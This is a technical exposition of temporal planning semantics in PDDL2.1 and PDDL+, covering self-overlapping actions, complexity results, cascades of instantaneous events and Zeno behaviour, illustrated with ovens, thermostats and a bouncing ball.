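The pairing does matter when an effect at the end depends on a condition at the start. Suppose a loaf counts as bread only if the oven was hot when the dough went in. The oven is cold at minute 1, but it is hot by minute 6 and stays hot. As with the match in the dark basement, the start of the action has to set a memory fact that the end can check.

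If both copies shared one memory fact, the start at minute 1 would leave it false and the start at minute 6 would make it true. The first copy would then add a loaf when it ended at minute 41, even though its dough went into a cold oven. Fox and Long prevent this by giving each application of the action its own memory fact, so the first copy's fact stays false. The plan then makes one loaf, but when it appears depends on which start is paired with which end. At minute 43, there is no bread if the bake that started at minute 6 ends at minute 46, but there is one loaf if it ends at minute 41. Two plans with the same start and end times therefore pass through different states.

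A validator can easily provide the extra facts because it has the finished plan and can create one fact per line. A planner, which is still looking for the plan, needs enough memory facts for all the copies that might run at once, and the model doesn't specify how many that is.

### Pending ends as a store of information

Even without conditional effects, a running copy of an action carries information. An action of length d that starts at time t must end at t + d, whatever else the plan does, so starting it stores information that comes back d time units later. Some early computers stored data this way, as pulses that travelled down a tube of mercury and that the machine fed back in whenever they came out.

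Take two actions, "one" and "zero", that each last 10 time units. The end of "one" makes a fact called "bit" true, and the end of "zero" makes it false. A plan can store the sequence 1, 0, 1 as follows:

| Time | Change | Bit afterwards | Ends still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "one" starts | false | 1 at time 11 |
| 2 | "zero" starts | false | 1 at 11, 0 at 12 |
| 3 | "one" starts again | false | 1 at 11, 0 at 12, 1 at 13 |
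| 11 | first "one" ends | true | 0 at 12, 1 at 13 |
| 12 | "zero" ends | false | 1 at 13 |
| 13 | second "one" ends | true | none |

Between times 3 and 11, the same facts are true whatever the sequence is, and only the pending ends distinguish one sequence from another. To keep the sequence for longer, the plan starts the matching action again after each end, and suitable start conditions can force it to do so accurately. Without self-overlap, each action has at most one pending end, so the two actions could not store this sequence.

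The capacity depends on how many copies fit into one duration. If starts may be 0.01 apart, an action of length 10 can have about 1,000 copies pending. An action of length 1,000,000 can have about 100 million, although its duration has only five more digits. The capacity therefore grows exponentially with the number of digits in the duration. Each stored bit doubles the number of possible contents, so a model whose description has size n can reach roughly 2^(2ⁿ) situations. In a classical planning problem, which has no time, n facts give only 2ⁿ states.

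Rintanen proved that plans may have to pass through that many situations. His planning language has rules that can refer to a fact's value a fixed number of steps ago, which plays the same role as a pending end. He used it to build a binary counter whose digits appear one at a time, least significant first. For a number with m digits, each new digit copies the one from m steps earlier, or reverses it while there is still a 1 to carry. With m = 4, the digits 1100 (the number 3) become 0010 (the number 4). The carry turns both leading ones into zeros, then turns the next zero into a one and stops. The goal requires m ones in a row, so every plan has to count all the way up. With m = 4 the counter passes through 16 numbers, but m can be 2ⁿ. At n = 5 it has 32 digits and passes through more than four billion numbers.

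Under non-zero separation, even an action of length 10 can have any finite number of copies running at once, so no bound on that number computed in advance holds for every plan.

### How hard planning becomes

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources that a computer needs to solve them. The classes that matter here are these:

- **PSPACE** contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input.
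- **EXPSPACE** allows the memory to grow exponentially.
- A problem is **complete** for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it efficiently.
- A problem is **undecidable** if no program gives the right answer for every input.

Rintanen worked with whole-number time. He showed that planning in his general language is EXPSPACE-complete and outlined how to carry the hardness over to PDDL with self-overlap. Without self-overlap, and with fixed durations, he could translate temporal planning into classical planning, which is PSPACE-complete. The translation gives each action a single counter. An action can start only when its counter is at −1, which excludes a second copy, and starting it sets the counter to the action's duration. Special actions then move time forward by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and reduce every active counter by the same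 amount, but may not skip past the end of any action. With unrestricted overlap, the translation would need exponentially many counters, and Rintanen maintained that nobody had understood the importance of this before. Fox and Long responded the same year in *A Note on Concurrency and Complexity in Temporal Planning*, which linked the issue to earlier results on compiling away conditional effects.

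Gigante and colleagues extended the analysis to continuous time and flexible durations, and Gigante, Micheli and colleagues (2022) presented the results again in a journal article of the same title. The question is whether a given problem has any valid plan:

| | ε-separation | Non-zero separation |
|---|---|---|
| Without self-overlap | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| With self-overlap | EXPSPACE-complete | undecidable |

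These results apply to models that contain only facts. Malte Helmert showed in 2002 that planning with numeric quantities is undecidable even without durations. So banning self-overlap makes planning decidable only if the modeller also leaves out numbers or keeps them within fixed limits.

Even though the problem is undecidable, a program could find a valid plan whenever one exists by checking every finite plan with rational times, one by one. If there were no valid plan, this search would run forever, and no program could recognise every unsolvable problem.

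### Why one copy per action keeps planning in PSPACE

For the top row of the table, Gigante and colleagues translate planning problems into *timed automata*. These are hybrid automata whose only numeric variables are clocks that all advance at the same rate. Their modes are called locations, and their jumps can test the clocks against constants and reset them. Deciding whether a timed automaton can reach a given location was already known to be in PSPACE, so the researchers only have to keep the automaton small.

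The automaton can't have one location per state, since 30 facts give over a billion states, so it stores each fact's truth value in a clock. After every happening, it sets a global clock to 0, the clock of each true fact to 1 and the clock of each false fact to 0. If 3.7 time units then pass, the global clock reads 3.7, a true fact's clock reads 4.7 and a false fact's clock reads 3.7. Subtracting the global clock still gives 1 for a true fact and 0 for a false one, so the automaton can recover each truth value.

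Each action has a "running" flag, stored in the same way, and two ordinary clocks that measure the time since its last start and its last end. At each happening, the automaton goes through all starts and ends, choosing which occur. It checks their conditions, the durations of actions that end, and the gaps to earlier mutex changes. Then it applies the effects and checks the invariants of all actions still running. The two separation rules differ only in whether the gap test requires a clock to read more than 0 or at least ε, so they lead to the same complexity.

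This works because one clock per action is enough to time one copy. If a second copy started, it would reset the clock, and the automaton would no longer record when the first one had begun. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* builds on this translation, combines it with another one and verifies the result with a theorem prover. Its proof also fills gaps in earlier informal proofs, for instance about the order in which jumps occur.

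With self-overlap and a fixed ε, the same method works on a larger problem. If Dmax is the longest duration in the model, Gigante and colleagues replace each action with

k = Dmax / ε

numbered copies, none of which may overlap itself. The bake action with a fixed duration of 40 minutes needs 4,000 copies at ε = 0.01. Since k is exponential in the number of digits, the polynomial memory of the original method becomes exponential, which puts the problem in EXPSPACE. The bound assumes that two starts of the same action are always mutex. Under the paper's own definition this holds only if the start changes something that it also tests, as "bake" does with the dough. For other actions, the bound needs a stricter definition or a further argument.

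### Laying tiles with overlapping actions

Gigante and colleagues use tiling problems to show that planning with self-overlap is this hard. A tiling problem has a finite set of tile types and rules for which types may lie side by side and which may lie one below another. The task is to fill a rectangle that starts with a given tile in one corner and ends with a given tile in the opposite corner. If the rectangle may have any width, the problem is undecidable, because the rows can represent the successive contents of a computer's memory, and a method for solving all tiling problems would therefore also determine whether any given program ever stops. If the width has an upper limit, written in binary, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete.

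In the translation, each tile type becomes an action that lasts 1 time unit, and starting the action lays a tile. One group of facts records the tile laid most recently, which is the left-hand neighbour of the next one. Another group records the tile whose action ended most recently. Here is the beginning of a plan for two types, A and B, with the rule that neighbours must differ:

| Time | Change | Tile's place | Neighbours checked |
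|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | A starts | row 1, column 1 | none |
| 1.3 | B starts | row 1, column 2 | A on the left |
| 1.6 | A starts | row 1, column 3 | B on the left |
| 2.0 | first A ends | | |
| 2.1 | B starts | row 2, column 1 | A above |
| 2.3 | first B ends | | |
| 2.4 | A starts | row 2, column 2 | B on the left, B above |
| 2.6 | second A ends | | |
| 2.7 | B starts | row 2, column 3 | A on the left, A above |

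The first end, at 2.0, closes the first row and fixes the width at three. After that, a flag makes starts and ends alternate, so every row has the same width. All the actions have the same duration, so they end in the order in which they started, and the tile whose action has just ended is always the one above the next position. A closing action completes the pattern, and the plan reaches the goal only if the last tile has the required type.

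At any moment, the facts describe only a couple of tiles, and the pending ends of running actions encode the rest of the row. A wide row must repeat tile types because there are only finitely many, so some action must overlap another copy of itself. Under non-zero separation, a row of any width fits into 1 time unit, so a program that could always decide whether a plan exists could also solve every tiling problem, which is impossible.

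Under ε-separation, the same construction handles widths up to a limit n if ε is small enough. Gigante and colleagues choose ε = 1/(2n − 2), which seems slightly too large. The first tile in a later row has n − 1 ends and n − 1 other starts between its own start and end, which leaves 2n − 1 gaps. With ε = 1/(2n − 1) everything fits, and the conclusion is the same.

The undecidability result thus depends on the language allowing changes to be arbitrarily close together, in plans that no real oven could run. The same feature let the person in the basement pick up a million coins by the light of one match.

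### Identical loaves and accidental copies

Self-overlap can arise in ordinary models. If a modeller represents interchangeable pieces of dough as a number, baking two loaves at once means overlapping two copies of the same action. Suppose a bake lasts 40 minutes and the baker needs ten loaves. If bakes can overlap, with starts ε = 0.01 minutes apart, all ten can finish 40.09 minutes after the first one starts. If the rules forbid self-overlap and require the same gap between consecutive bakes, the tenth loaf comes out after 400.09 minutes. With a one-hour deadline, the ban makes the problem unsolvable.

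However, the model above also lets the baker put a thousand loaves into the oven within about ten minutes, because its author never specified the oven's capacity. In other models, overlap makes no physical sense, as when a rover plugs itself into the same charger twice at once. In both cases, the author probably pictured one run of the action at a time and wrote conditions to suit that.

Rintanen looked through temporal planning problems from research papers and competitions and found none that required an action to overlap itself. This is decent evidence that a ban would have done little harm in 2007, but a problem that doesn't require self-overlap may still have much shorter plans with it, as in the example of the ten loaves. Also, people who write benchmarks for existing planners have little reason to include a feature the planners may not support. The assumption is still in use. *Compiling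 Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* makes the absence of self-overlap one of its conditions for a valid plan.

### A running flag or numbered copies

The simplest repair is a flag that is true while the action runs:

```
bake (oven o)               duration = 40
  needed at the start:      dough is at least 1;  o is not baking
  changed at the start:     dough falls by 1;  o is baking
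  changed at the end:       bread rises by 1;  o is no longer baking
```

Preventing self-overlap with a flag adds one fact for each ground action. The compilation in *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* inserts such flags automatically, along with a clock for each durative action. With the flag, each end can belong only to the latest start, so a single memory fact is enough for each conditional effect. The flag also limits the baker to one loaf at a time. In PDDL2.1, the end of one bake changes the flag that the next start tests, so the two are mutex and need a gap between them. A model that relied on one bake starting exactly when another ended would no longer work.

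The other repair keeps the overlap but gives every copy a number:

```
bake (oven o, place i)      duration = 40
  needed at the start:      dough is at least 1;  place i in o is free
  changed at the start:     dough falls by 1;  place i is not free
  changed at the end:       bread rises by 1;  place i is free
```

An oven with six places gives six ground actions, each with its own flag and, if necessary, its own memory fact. Six loaves can bake together, and a seventh has to wait. However, this makes the model larger and adds a great deal of symmetry. Six pieces of dough can be assigned to six places in 720 ways, and a planner that does not treat these as equivalent may explore many of them.

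If the oven has a known capacity, the modeller can set the number of copies, k, to that capacity. Otherwise, the only safe choice under ε-separation is k = Dmax/ε, which is 4,000 copies for this action at ε = 0.01 and 40,000 at ε = 0.001. Under non-zero separation, no finite number of copies covers every plan that the original model allowed.

A modeller might instead add a numeric variable, "room", which is initially 6, falls by 1 when a bake starts and rises by 1 when one ends. This limits the oven to six loaves at once without numbering the places. But the six bakes are still copies of one ground action, so it is still unclear which end belongs to which start, and a planner that assumes no self-overlap will still schedule the bakes one at a time.

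## What happens when events trigger further events at the same instant?

A flood event can wet a socket, which triggers a short circuit, which puts out the light, all at time 11. Such a chain of events at one time point, each triggered by the one before, is an *event cascade*. It takes no time, however many events it contains, and the plan does not list them.

Events can cascade because they follow their causes without an ε gap, since no executive has to react. Howey and colleagues place an event after its cause but at the same time, and do not apply the mutex test to the pair. They set aside one case, in which the event represents the response of someone the planner does not control, such as a caretaker who turns off the water, because that person needs time to react and an event allows none.

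### One time point, several states

A clock reading alone is not enough to identify a state. At time 11, the bath is full, the water is running and the floor is dry. After the flood, still at time 11, the flow is zero and the floor is wet. Percassi, Scala and Vallati (2023), in *A Practical Approach to Discretised PDDL+ Problems by Translation to Numeric Planning*, therefore use *superdense time*, in which a time point is a pair ⟨t, n⟩, where t is the clock reading and n counts steps at that reading. The point ⟨t₁, n₁⟩ comes before ⟨t₂, n₂⟩ if t₁ < t₂, or if t₁ = t₂ and n₁ < n₂. The flood takes the bathroom from ⟨11, 0⟩ to ⟨11, 1⟩. Processes change numbers only when the clock advances.

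Their example of a cascade has three events. One sets x to 1 when x is 0, one sets it to 2 when it is 1, and one sets it to 3 when it is 2. If x is 0 at time t, this happens:

| Time point | x | Event triggered |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨t, 0⟩ | 0 | set x to 1 |
| ⟨t, 1⟩ | 1 | set x to 2 |
| ⟨t, 2⟩ | 2 | set x to 3 |
| ⟨t, 3⟩ | 3 | none |

Time can advance only from the last row. Percassi and colleagues also require that no event is triggered at the final time point of a plan, so a plan cannot reach the goal "x is 2" by stopping halfway down the table. Fox and Long were less careful in 2006. Their definitions let a run of the automaton stop at any step, even before the events of its last instant, but a plan achieves the goal only if every run that matches it ends in a goal state. Taken literally, these definitions prevent any plan from achieving a goal through an event that follows its last action.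 Fox and Long surely meant runs that include all forced events.

The invariants of durative actions are also not checked in the intermediate states of a cascade, because Howey and colleagues check no invariant between two happenings at the same time. Suppose bread bakes from time 1 to 41 and the oven must have power throughout. At time 20 a fuse blows, and a second event starts a generator. The power is on at ⟨20, 0⟩, off at ⟨20, 1⟩ and on again at ⟨20, 2⟩, and the invariant still counts as satisfied. This is reasonable for an oven, but might not be if someone reused the model for a computer, which would restart.

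### When may an event fire again?

Howey and colleagues let an event fire when its condition *becomes* true. It cannot fire again until its condition has been false at an intermediate time, and a change within the same instant doesn't count. Each ground event therefore fires at most once per instant (the *once-per-instant* rule), so a cascade can't be longer than the list of ground events. That list is always finite, though it may be long. In their example, an explosion needs a kitchen with a gas leak and a lit match, so 5 kitchens and 362 matches yield 1,810 ground events.

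More recent work on discretised PDDL+ uses a different rule, called here the *run-to-completion* rule. *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* defines the *event completion* of a state as the result of repeatedly applying any event applicable in the current state until none is. This happens at the beginning of every time step and after every action. The step-by-step definition of a cascade by Percassi and colleagues works in the same way. So do Fox and Long's automata, in which time cannot pass while the condition of any event is true, whether or not that event has already fired.

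Two small events are enough to separate the rules:

```
event 1    condition:  p is true and x is at least 0
           effect:     p becomes false, q becomes true, x rises by 1
event 2    condition:  q is true and x is at least 0
           effect:     q becomes false, p becomes true
```

The condition on x always holds here and is included because Fox and Long require every event to have at least one numeric condition. At first p and q are false and x is 0. The plan has one action, at time 1, which makes p true.

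| Time point | Change just made | True fact | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨1, 0⟩ | none | none | 0 |
| ⟨1, 1⟩ | the action | p | 0 |
| ⟨1, 2⟩ | event 1 | q | 1 |
| ⟨1, 3⟩ | event 2 | p | 1 |
| ⟨1, 4⟩ | event 1 again | q | 2 |
| ⟨1, 5⟩ | event 2 again | p | 2 |
| … | … | … | … |

Under the once-per-instant rule, the table ends at ⟨1, 3⟩ with x = 1. The condition of event 1 is true again, but it was false only within the instant, so the event stays idle as time advances. If the plan makes p false at time 5 and true at time 6, both events fire once more and x becomes 2. x then counts how many times the plan has switched p on, which is quite possibly what the author wanted.

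Under the run-to-completion rule, the table has no last row. There is no final state at time 1 from which the clock could advance, so no plan that includes this action has a complete execution. This is Zeno behaviour in its most extreme form, since the infinitely many changes take no time at all. (Events can also pile up at distinct times that get ever closer.)

The choice of rule also affects published models. Howey and colleagues describe a thermostat with a "too hot" event. When the temperature exceeds 15 degrees, the event sets the temperature's acceleration to −2, so the temperature soon stops rising and falls. But the event doesn't change the temperature itself, which is still above 15. Under the once-per-instant rule, the event fires once and the room cools. Under the run-to-completion rule, the event remains applicable and fires without end, so in Fox and Long's 2006 automata the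 clock stops as soon as the room is too hot.

### Conditions that are true from the start

If an event fires only when its condition becomes true, then no event fires in the initial state, a consequence Howey and colleagues accept. An event whose condition holds at the start cannot fire until the condition has become false and then true again.

Suppose the bath starts full this time, with 100 litres in it and water flowing in at 10 litres a minute. Under the once-per-instant rule, the flood event doesn't fire. After 5 minutes the model has 150 litres in a 100-litre bath, and the floor is dry. A plan that has to keep the floor dry can succeed by leaving the tap alone. If somebody closes the tap at minute 5 and opens it again at minute 6, the room floods at minute 6, because the event's condition was false while the tap was closed. Under the run-to-completion rule, the floor is wet at time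 0, before the planner can do anything.

Both results could surprise a modeller, although the second is at least physically sensible. With run-to-completion, the author of a model has to make sure that the starting situation does not set off something disastrous. Percassi and colleagues do this for a problem about cars that overtake one another, where a crash event fires if two cars in the same lane are closer than a critical distance. They add a condition on the starting positions to prevent a crash at time 0. (As printed, the condition requires the cars to be *closer* than the critical distance, which must be the reverse of what they intended.)

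### What a single action can set off

Suppose a factory has 1,001 conveyor stations in a row, and the modeller writes an event that moves a parcel from each station to the next. If a plan puts a parcel on the first station at time 1, the parcel also reaches the last station at time 1. Both rules allow this because each of the 1,000 ground events fires only once. If the moves were PDDL2.1 actions, each would be mutex with the one before, and at ε = 0.01 the last move could happen no earlier than time 11. The modeller may have treated each move as instantaneous because one belt takes so little time, but the ignored time adds up over a thousand belts.

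Run-to-completion allows much longer chains than the number of events suggests. Let n facts stand for the digits of a binary number, all 0 at the start, and number the digits from the right. For each digit i there is one event:

```
count i    condition:  digit i is 0, and every digit to its right is 1
           effect:     digit i becomes 1, and every digit to its right becomes 0
```

Again, each event also needs a numeric condition that always holds. An action that switches the counter on makes its three digits run through 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. Exactly one event is applicable at each value except the last, where none is. With n digits and one event per digit, the cascade has 2ⁿ − 1 steps, so 30 events produce more than a billion changes at one instant. Under the rule that each event can occur only once per instant, the counter stops at 010, because the next step would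 require the rightmost digit's event to occur a second time.

In Rintanen's counter, the plan had to include the overlapping actions that did the counting. Here, a single action starts a cascade of events that counts, and a planner can use this to avoid a search. Suppose the digits represent 30 valves, open or closed, and the counting events also require that the current combination fails some test, such as giving the right pressure. The cascade then stops at the first combination that passes. The plan reaches that setting with one action and in zero time, but whoever checks the plan must work through up to about a billion combinations.

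If events change only facts, checking a cascade is a finite task. There are only 2ⁿ combinations of n facts, so a cascade with more than 2ⁿ steps has visited some state twice. If the order of events makes no difference, the cascade will then repeat forever, and a program can detect this. If events can also change numbers without limit, a cascade may continue forever without repeating a state.

Fox and Long made use of this in 2006 to prove that PDDL+ is strictly more expressive than PDDL2.1. They encoded a *register machine*, a very simple computer that can nevertheless run any program. Its memory consists of registers, each of which holds a whole number that can be arbitrarily large. It has three kinds of instruction: add 1 to a register, subtract 1 from a register or jump elsewhere if it is already 0, and halt. This program adds register A to register B:

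```
line 0:  if A is 0, go to line 2; otherwise subtract 1 from A and go to line 1
line 1:  add 1 to B and go to line 0
line 2:  halt
```

In the encoding, a fact records the current line, and each line becomes one event. The event for line 0 has the condition "at line 0". It deletes that fact, and its conditional effects either set the current line to 2, or lower A and set the current line to 1. If A is 2 and B is 3, an action that starts the program triggers the events for lines 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 2, in that order and all at the same instant. B is then 5 and the machine has halted.

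Now let the goal be "halted". The plan that consists only of the start action is valid exactly when the program halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so no plan validator can give the right answer for every PDDL+ plan. (The printed proof has two slips. Its events lack the numeric condition that the paper's own definition demands, and the plan names an event in place of the start action. Both are easy to correct.)

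The difficulty comes from leaving events out of the plan. A PDDL2.1 plan lists every discrete change, so a checker can work through the list and stop at its end. Fox and Long considered listing events in plans too, but decided against it. A planner may know only roughly when an event will occur, or may be able to show that certain events don't affect the goal, so requiring an exact record of them would be unreasonable. The lists could also be long. In their example of a battery that charges and discharges in the background of two activities, the PDDL2.1 version of the plan needs 28 more actions to reproduce the battery's behaviour. They prefer to restrict the models, for instance by ruling out cascades.

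The proof depends on run-to-completion. Under the once-per-instant rule, the adding program stops after lines 0 and 1, with A at 1 and B at 4, because line 0's event can't fire again at that instant. But the rule doesn't make every plan checkable. A modeller can add a timer that rises by 1 every minute, let each line's event require the timer to be at least 1, and have the event reset it to 0. The machine then runs one line per minute, and no event has to fire twice at the same instant. Howey and colleagues test the goal after the last event, and deciding whether there is a last event again means deciding whether the program halts. This problem doesn't arise if the plan has a stated end, as it does for Percassi and colleagues, because only finitely many one-minute steps can happen before that end.

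### Heads or tails

Several events can be triggered at the same step, and their order may then matter. Suppose a tossed coin is in the air, and two events each require it to be in the air at a height of at most 0. One event makes the coin show heads and the other makes it show tails. Both also end the flight, so whichever occurs first disables the other.

Howey and colleagues treat all events triggered at the same step as one happening and apply the same mutex rules to them as to actions. The heads and tails events are mutex, so any plan that tosses the coin is invalid.

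In Fox and Long's automata, either event can occur. They remark that this would let PDDL+ describe actions with uncertain outcomes, but their definitions would then let a planner win every toss:

```
1.0: (toss coin)
3.0: (collect winnings)
```

The second action, collecting the winnings, requires the coin to show heads. For the plan to be valid, the automaton must have a run that contains both actions, and the run with heads does. For the plan to achieve the goal, every run that contains both actions must end in a goal state. Runs with tails cannot contain the second action, so they do not count against the plan. The planner can therefore treat the toss as certain to come up heads.

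Fox and Long avoid this by considering only *event-deterministic* models. In every state where two events are applicable, both orders must be possible and lead to the same state. The coin model fails this requirement, so they exclude it. Batusov and Soutchanski describe this as sidestepping the problem. In their logical version, simultaneous events occur in an arbitrary order, and a plan is a sequence that includes the events. Without a further restriction, a planner can therefore write "heads" into the plan.

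Verifying determinism in general takes a lot of computation, because it may require checking every state of the model. The events with p and q, for example, conflict only if p and q are true together. In that case, event 1 followed by event 2 leaves only p true, and the opposite order leaves only q true. Verifying that the model is safe therefore means checking whether any sequence of actions and events makes both true. A faster test compares events in pairs. Events that are not mutex always commute, so a model without mutex events is deterministic, but the test also rejects many harmless models.

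The mutex rule for events also has a gap. It applies within a happening but not between two happenings at the same instant, which Howey and colleagues call "not entirely intuitive". In the oven example, where the fuse blows at time 20, suppose one event starts the generator when the power is off, and another spoils the dough when the power is off during baking. Both are triggered at ⟨20, 1⟩. The first changes a fact that the second tests, so they are mutex and the plan is invalid.

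Suppose the modeller adds a relay that closes when the power is lost and, once closed, starts the generator. At ⟨20, 1⟩ the relay closes and the dough spoils. These two events do not interfere with each other, and the generator starts one step later. The plan is now valid and the dough is ruined, although the power was off for no time. The result depends on how many events the modeller put in a chain that takes zero time. Fox and Long's requirement still excludes this model, because events in their automaton happen one at a time, and after the relay closes, either the generator could start next or the dough could spoil.

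The same conflict can arise when a modeller writes an invariant as an event. *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* does this with an event that marks the plan as failed if an action is running while its invariant is false. If the model also had the direct generator event, the plan would fail or succeed depending on which event came first.

### Events that switch themselves off

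Under run-to-completion, the simplest endless cascade is a single event that keeps triggering itself, such as one that adds 1 to x whenever x is at least 0. The usual fix requires every event to be *self-disabling*, meaning that its own effects always make its condition false. Percassi and colleagues take this rule from *Validating plans in the context of processes and exogenous events*, by Fox, Howey and Long. The bath's flood event already satisfies it because it sets the flow to zero.

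Other events need an extra condition. The thermostat's "too hot" event can also require an acceleration above −2, which no longer holds once the event has fired. The kitchen explosion leaves the gas leaking and the match lit, so it should also require that no explosion has happened yet. With these additions, each event fires once and the clock can advance.

This repair does not prevent the loop between p and q. Event 1 deletes p and event 2 deletes q, so both are self-disabling, but each restores the condition of the other. The counting events and the lines of the adding program are also self-disabling. Such a loop can be any length. If the 1,001 conveyor stations form a ring, the parcel circulates forever at a single instant, even though every event disables itself and becomes applicable again only after 1,000 others have occurred. Checking each event separately cannot reveal the fault,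 because it lies in how the events are connected.

Percassi and colleagues point out that cycles of several events are possible, and mention the assumption that an event is triggered at most once at any clock reading. Howey and colleagues use a similar rule to decide what happens, so under their rule the model with p and q is legitimate and ends with x = 1. The assumption that Percassi and colleagues mention instead restricts which models are allowed, and it excludes this one. In the earlier paper *Translations from Discretised PDDL+ to Numeric Planning*, Percassi, Scala and Vallati (2021) likewise assumed that the triggered events always form a finite, unique and acyclic sequence.

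The formal assumption in the 2023 paper is weaker, requiring only a finite number of spontaneous changes in any interval. This allows the 30-digit counter with its billion steps but excludes the loop between p and q. No program can check this assumption for every model whose events can change numbers without limit, because such a program could also decide which register machines halt.

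## Can infinitely many events fit into a finite time?

A dropped ball bounces lower and lower and finally lies still. The obvious PDDL+ model has a process that changes the ball's height and speed while it is in the air, and one event for hitting the floor:

```
bounce     condition:  height is at most 0;  speed is below 0
           effect:     speed becomes −c × speed
```

Speed is positive upwards, and the rebound factor c, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its speed that the ball keeps at each bounce. Each bounce makes the speed positive, which disables the bounce event until the ball has risen and fallen again. The event therefore cannot repeat at a single instant, but infinitely many bounces still occur in a finite time.

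If the ball leaves the floor at speed v and gravity is g, it stays in the air for 2v/g. The next flight lasts 2vc/g, the one after that 2vc²/g, and so on. Infinitely many flights together last

2v/g × (1 + c + c² + …) = 2v / (g(1 − c)).

Let g = 10 and c = 0.5, and let the plan's only action drop the ball from a height of 20 at time 1. The ball lands at time 3 at speed 20 and leaves the floor at speed 10, so all its flights after that landing take a total of 4 time units.

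| Bounce | Time | Speed afterwards | Length of next flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 9 | 6.984 | 0.039 | 0.008 |

Every bounce happens before time 7, and there is no last one. If the units are metres and seconds, the ball rises less than a tenth of a millimetre on its ninth flight. By then, it is no longer realistic to assume that an impact takes no time and always halves the ball's speed.

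A program that works through the bounces one by one never reaches time 7. Howey and colleagues add that the bounces soon come too close together to have different time stamps, however accurately the program measures time. With standard 64-bit numbers, this happens after about 50 bounces.

### What is true at the limit?

Howey and colleagues ask what a validator could conclude about the moment at which the events converge if it could measure time exactly and process infinitely many events. For the ball there is a sensible answer, because its height and speed both approach 0. In general, if the sequence of states converges, each number approaches a limit, and the facts must eventually stop changing because there are only finitely many of them. The validator could calculate the limit state, apply it at time 7 and continue, but it would also have to account for anything the bounces had triggered.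 Howey and colleagues consider this extremely difficult in general and unlikely to be of practical value.

Now suppose that each bounce also flips a lamp's switch, so the lamp is on after odd-numbered bounces and off after even-numbered ones. Since there is no last bounce, nothing determines whether the lamp is on at time 7. A count of the bounces has no value at time 7 either. Howey and colleagues treat such facts and numbers as undefined from then on. A plan can still have a definite outcome if it sets each undefined fact or number again before anything reads it. For example, a plan that switches the lamp off at time 8 can rely on it being off at time 9, but not at time 7.5.

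### Switching with no first instant

A thermostat can cause the same problem without shrinking bounces. Suppose a room warms by 1 degree a minute when its heater is on and cools by 1 degree a minute when it is off. One event turns the heater off when the temperature is above 20, and another turns it on when the temperature is below 20. If the room starts at 18 degrees with the heater on, it reaches 20 after 2 minutes. The heater should turn off as soon as the temperature is above 20, but there is no first moment when it is. For any moment after 2 minutes, such as 2.001, there is an earlier one, such as 2.0005, when the temperature was already above 20.

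Engineers call rapid switching around a single value *chattering*. Here the temperature would stay at 20 while the heater, like the lamp, had no settled state. In Fox and Long's automata, however, the heater cannot go off at minute 2, because the temperature is exactly 20 and the event requires it to be above 20. Time cannot pass either, because the event's condition would be true during any interval that followed, however short. The clock therefore stops before either event has occurred. Changing the conditions to "at least 20" and "at most 20" does not help, because the two events then trigger each other endlessly at minute 2.

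The usual remedy is a gap between the two temperatures. If the heater goes off at 21 degrees and on at 19, it switches every 2 minutes. Howey and colleagues' thermostat has thresholds of 15 and 5 degrees, and other events limit the temperature change to 10 degrees per time unit, so moving between the thresholds takes at least 1 time unit. Both conditions are strict ("above 15", "below 5"), so taken literally they too have no first instant at which they hold. Howey and colleagues consider the distinction between strict and non-strict conditions meaningless in practice, because a program can only approximate the time of a crossing.

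The event that opens the mutex locks in *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* also has no first instant at which it can fire in continuous time. A process raises a number, gc, at a rate of 1, and whenever gc is above 0, the event resets it to 0 and opens all locks. If time advances in steps of δ, gc equals δ at the start of each tick, so the event fires once per tick. Over 5 time units, it fires 50 times at δ = 0.1 and 5,000 times at δ = 0.001. In continuous time, gc is above 0 at every moment after a reset. The paper says it uses discrete time because of the resulting Zeno behaviour. It adds that the construction also works under ε-separation, which makes the system essentially discrete.

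### Stopping the clock before the fire

A planner can exploit a run that never gets past a certain time. Suppose an unattended stove will set the house on fire at time 10, the planner has no action that turns it off, and the goal is an undamaged house. Fox and Long require every run that matches the plan to end in a goal state, and a run may continue after the last action. Doing nothing therefore fails, because some runs continue to time 10 and include the fire. But if the planner drops the ball at time 1, no run reaches time 7, so the house is undamaged in every run and the plan achieves the goal.

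This depends on how the definition treats missing runs. A rule that set the plan's end time at 12 and required a run that reached that time would reject the plan. Howey and colleagues' goal test would neither accept nor reject it, because the test applies after the last event and this plan has no last event.

*On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming* works through a well-known example from the study of hybrid automata, which has the same flaw in a less contrived form. Two tanks each leak 20 units of water per time unit, and a single movable arm supplies 30. Whenever the tank without the arm falls to 50 units, the arm switches to it instantly. Both tanks hold 100 units at time 10, when the arm starts at the right-hand tank. The arm then switches at 12.5, 16.25, 18.125 and 19.0625, and from the second switch onwards each interval is half as long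 as the one before.

The switches converge on time 20, and neither tank ever falls below 50 in the model. A planner that had to keep both levels at 50 or more could therefore start the arm and appear to succeed. Real tanks would fall below 50, because 40 units leak out for every 30 that come in. They would hold 100 units between them at time 20, and after that at least one would be below 50.

### The requirement that time diverge

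Researchers who verify automata have dealt with this problem for decades, because they also ask whether a model can reach a certain state, usually one that represents an error. Herbreteau and Srivathsan (2011), in *Coarse abstractions make Zeno behaviours difficult to detect*, define an infinite run with delays δ₀, δ₁, δ₂ and so on as Zeno if

δ₀ + δ₁ + δ₂ + … ≤ C for some number C.

Otherwise time *diverges*, meaning that it eventually exceeds every finite bound. A *timelock* is a state from which time diverges in no run. The dropped ball reaches a timelock because all its infinite runs are Zeno. The chattering thermostat reaches one without a Zeno run if its conditions are strict.

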